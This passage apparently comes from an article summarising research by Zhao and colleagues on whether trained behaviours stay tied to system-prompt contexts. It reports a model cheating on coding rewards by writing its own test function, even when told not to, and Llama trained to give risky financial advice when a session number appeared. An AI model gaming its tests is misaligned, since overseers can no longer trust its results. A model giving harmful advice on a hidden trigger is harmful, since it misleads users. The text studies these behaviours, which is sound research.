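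A related penalty worked in reinforcement learning, where the model received a reward for solving programming problems but could cheat by supplying its own test function. Without a penalty, it cheated in 42 to 55% of its answers, including 54% when instructed not to. The new penalty reduced this to at most 0.2% with all four prefixes. An ordinary penalty on changes with the training prefix also eliminated cheating, but accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with the new one. Confining cheating to the training context wouldn't explain why it stopped even with the training prefix. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the trick.

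### What spread between contexts rules out

If models stored contexts separately, a distinctive label should be enough to confine a behaviour to the context it marks. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Llama to give risky financial advice whenever the system prompt contained a particular session number. The model then gave harmful answers to general questions 57% of the time with the number and 49% without it, so ordinary training hardly tied the behaviour to the number, even though it was easy to recognise. When training included the penalty, the rates were 69% with the number and 3% without it, which shows that the model could learn the distinction when training required it.

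Fully separate storage can't explain this or the spread of goblins from the helpful-assistant prefix. But in the same experiments, some behaviours stayed almost entirely in one context, which suggests that models can also learn context-specific rules.

It is harder to distinguish the effect of a default persona from that of shared features in general. A behaviour might spread to any context that resembles the one used in training, and the default persona may resemble more contexts than an amnesiac persona does. The main analysis can't separate these explanations because it averages over all the other prefixes. A better test would use two personas that are close to each other but far from the default, such as two kinds of ghost. A behaviour trained in one should spread to the other if the model describes them by shared features, but not if only closeness to the default matters.

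Both models in these experiments had been post-trained, which gives them a strong assistant persona, and every context was an explicit system prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds when a model has to infer the context from a document or a long conversation. Shared features could matter more, and the default less, in a base model, which does not usually start from such a persona.
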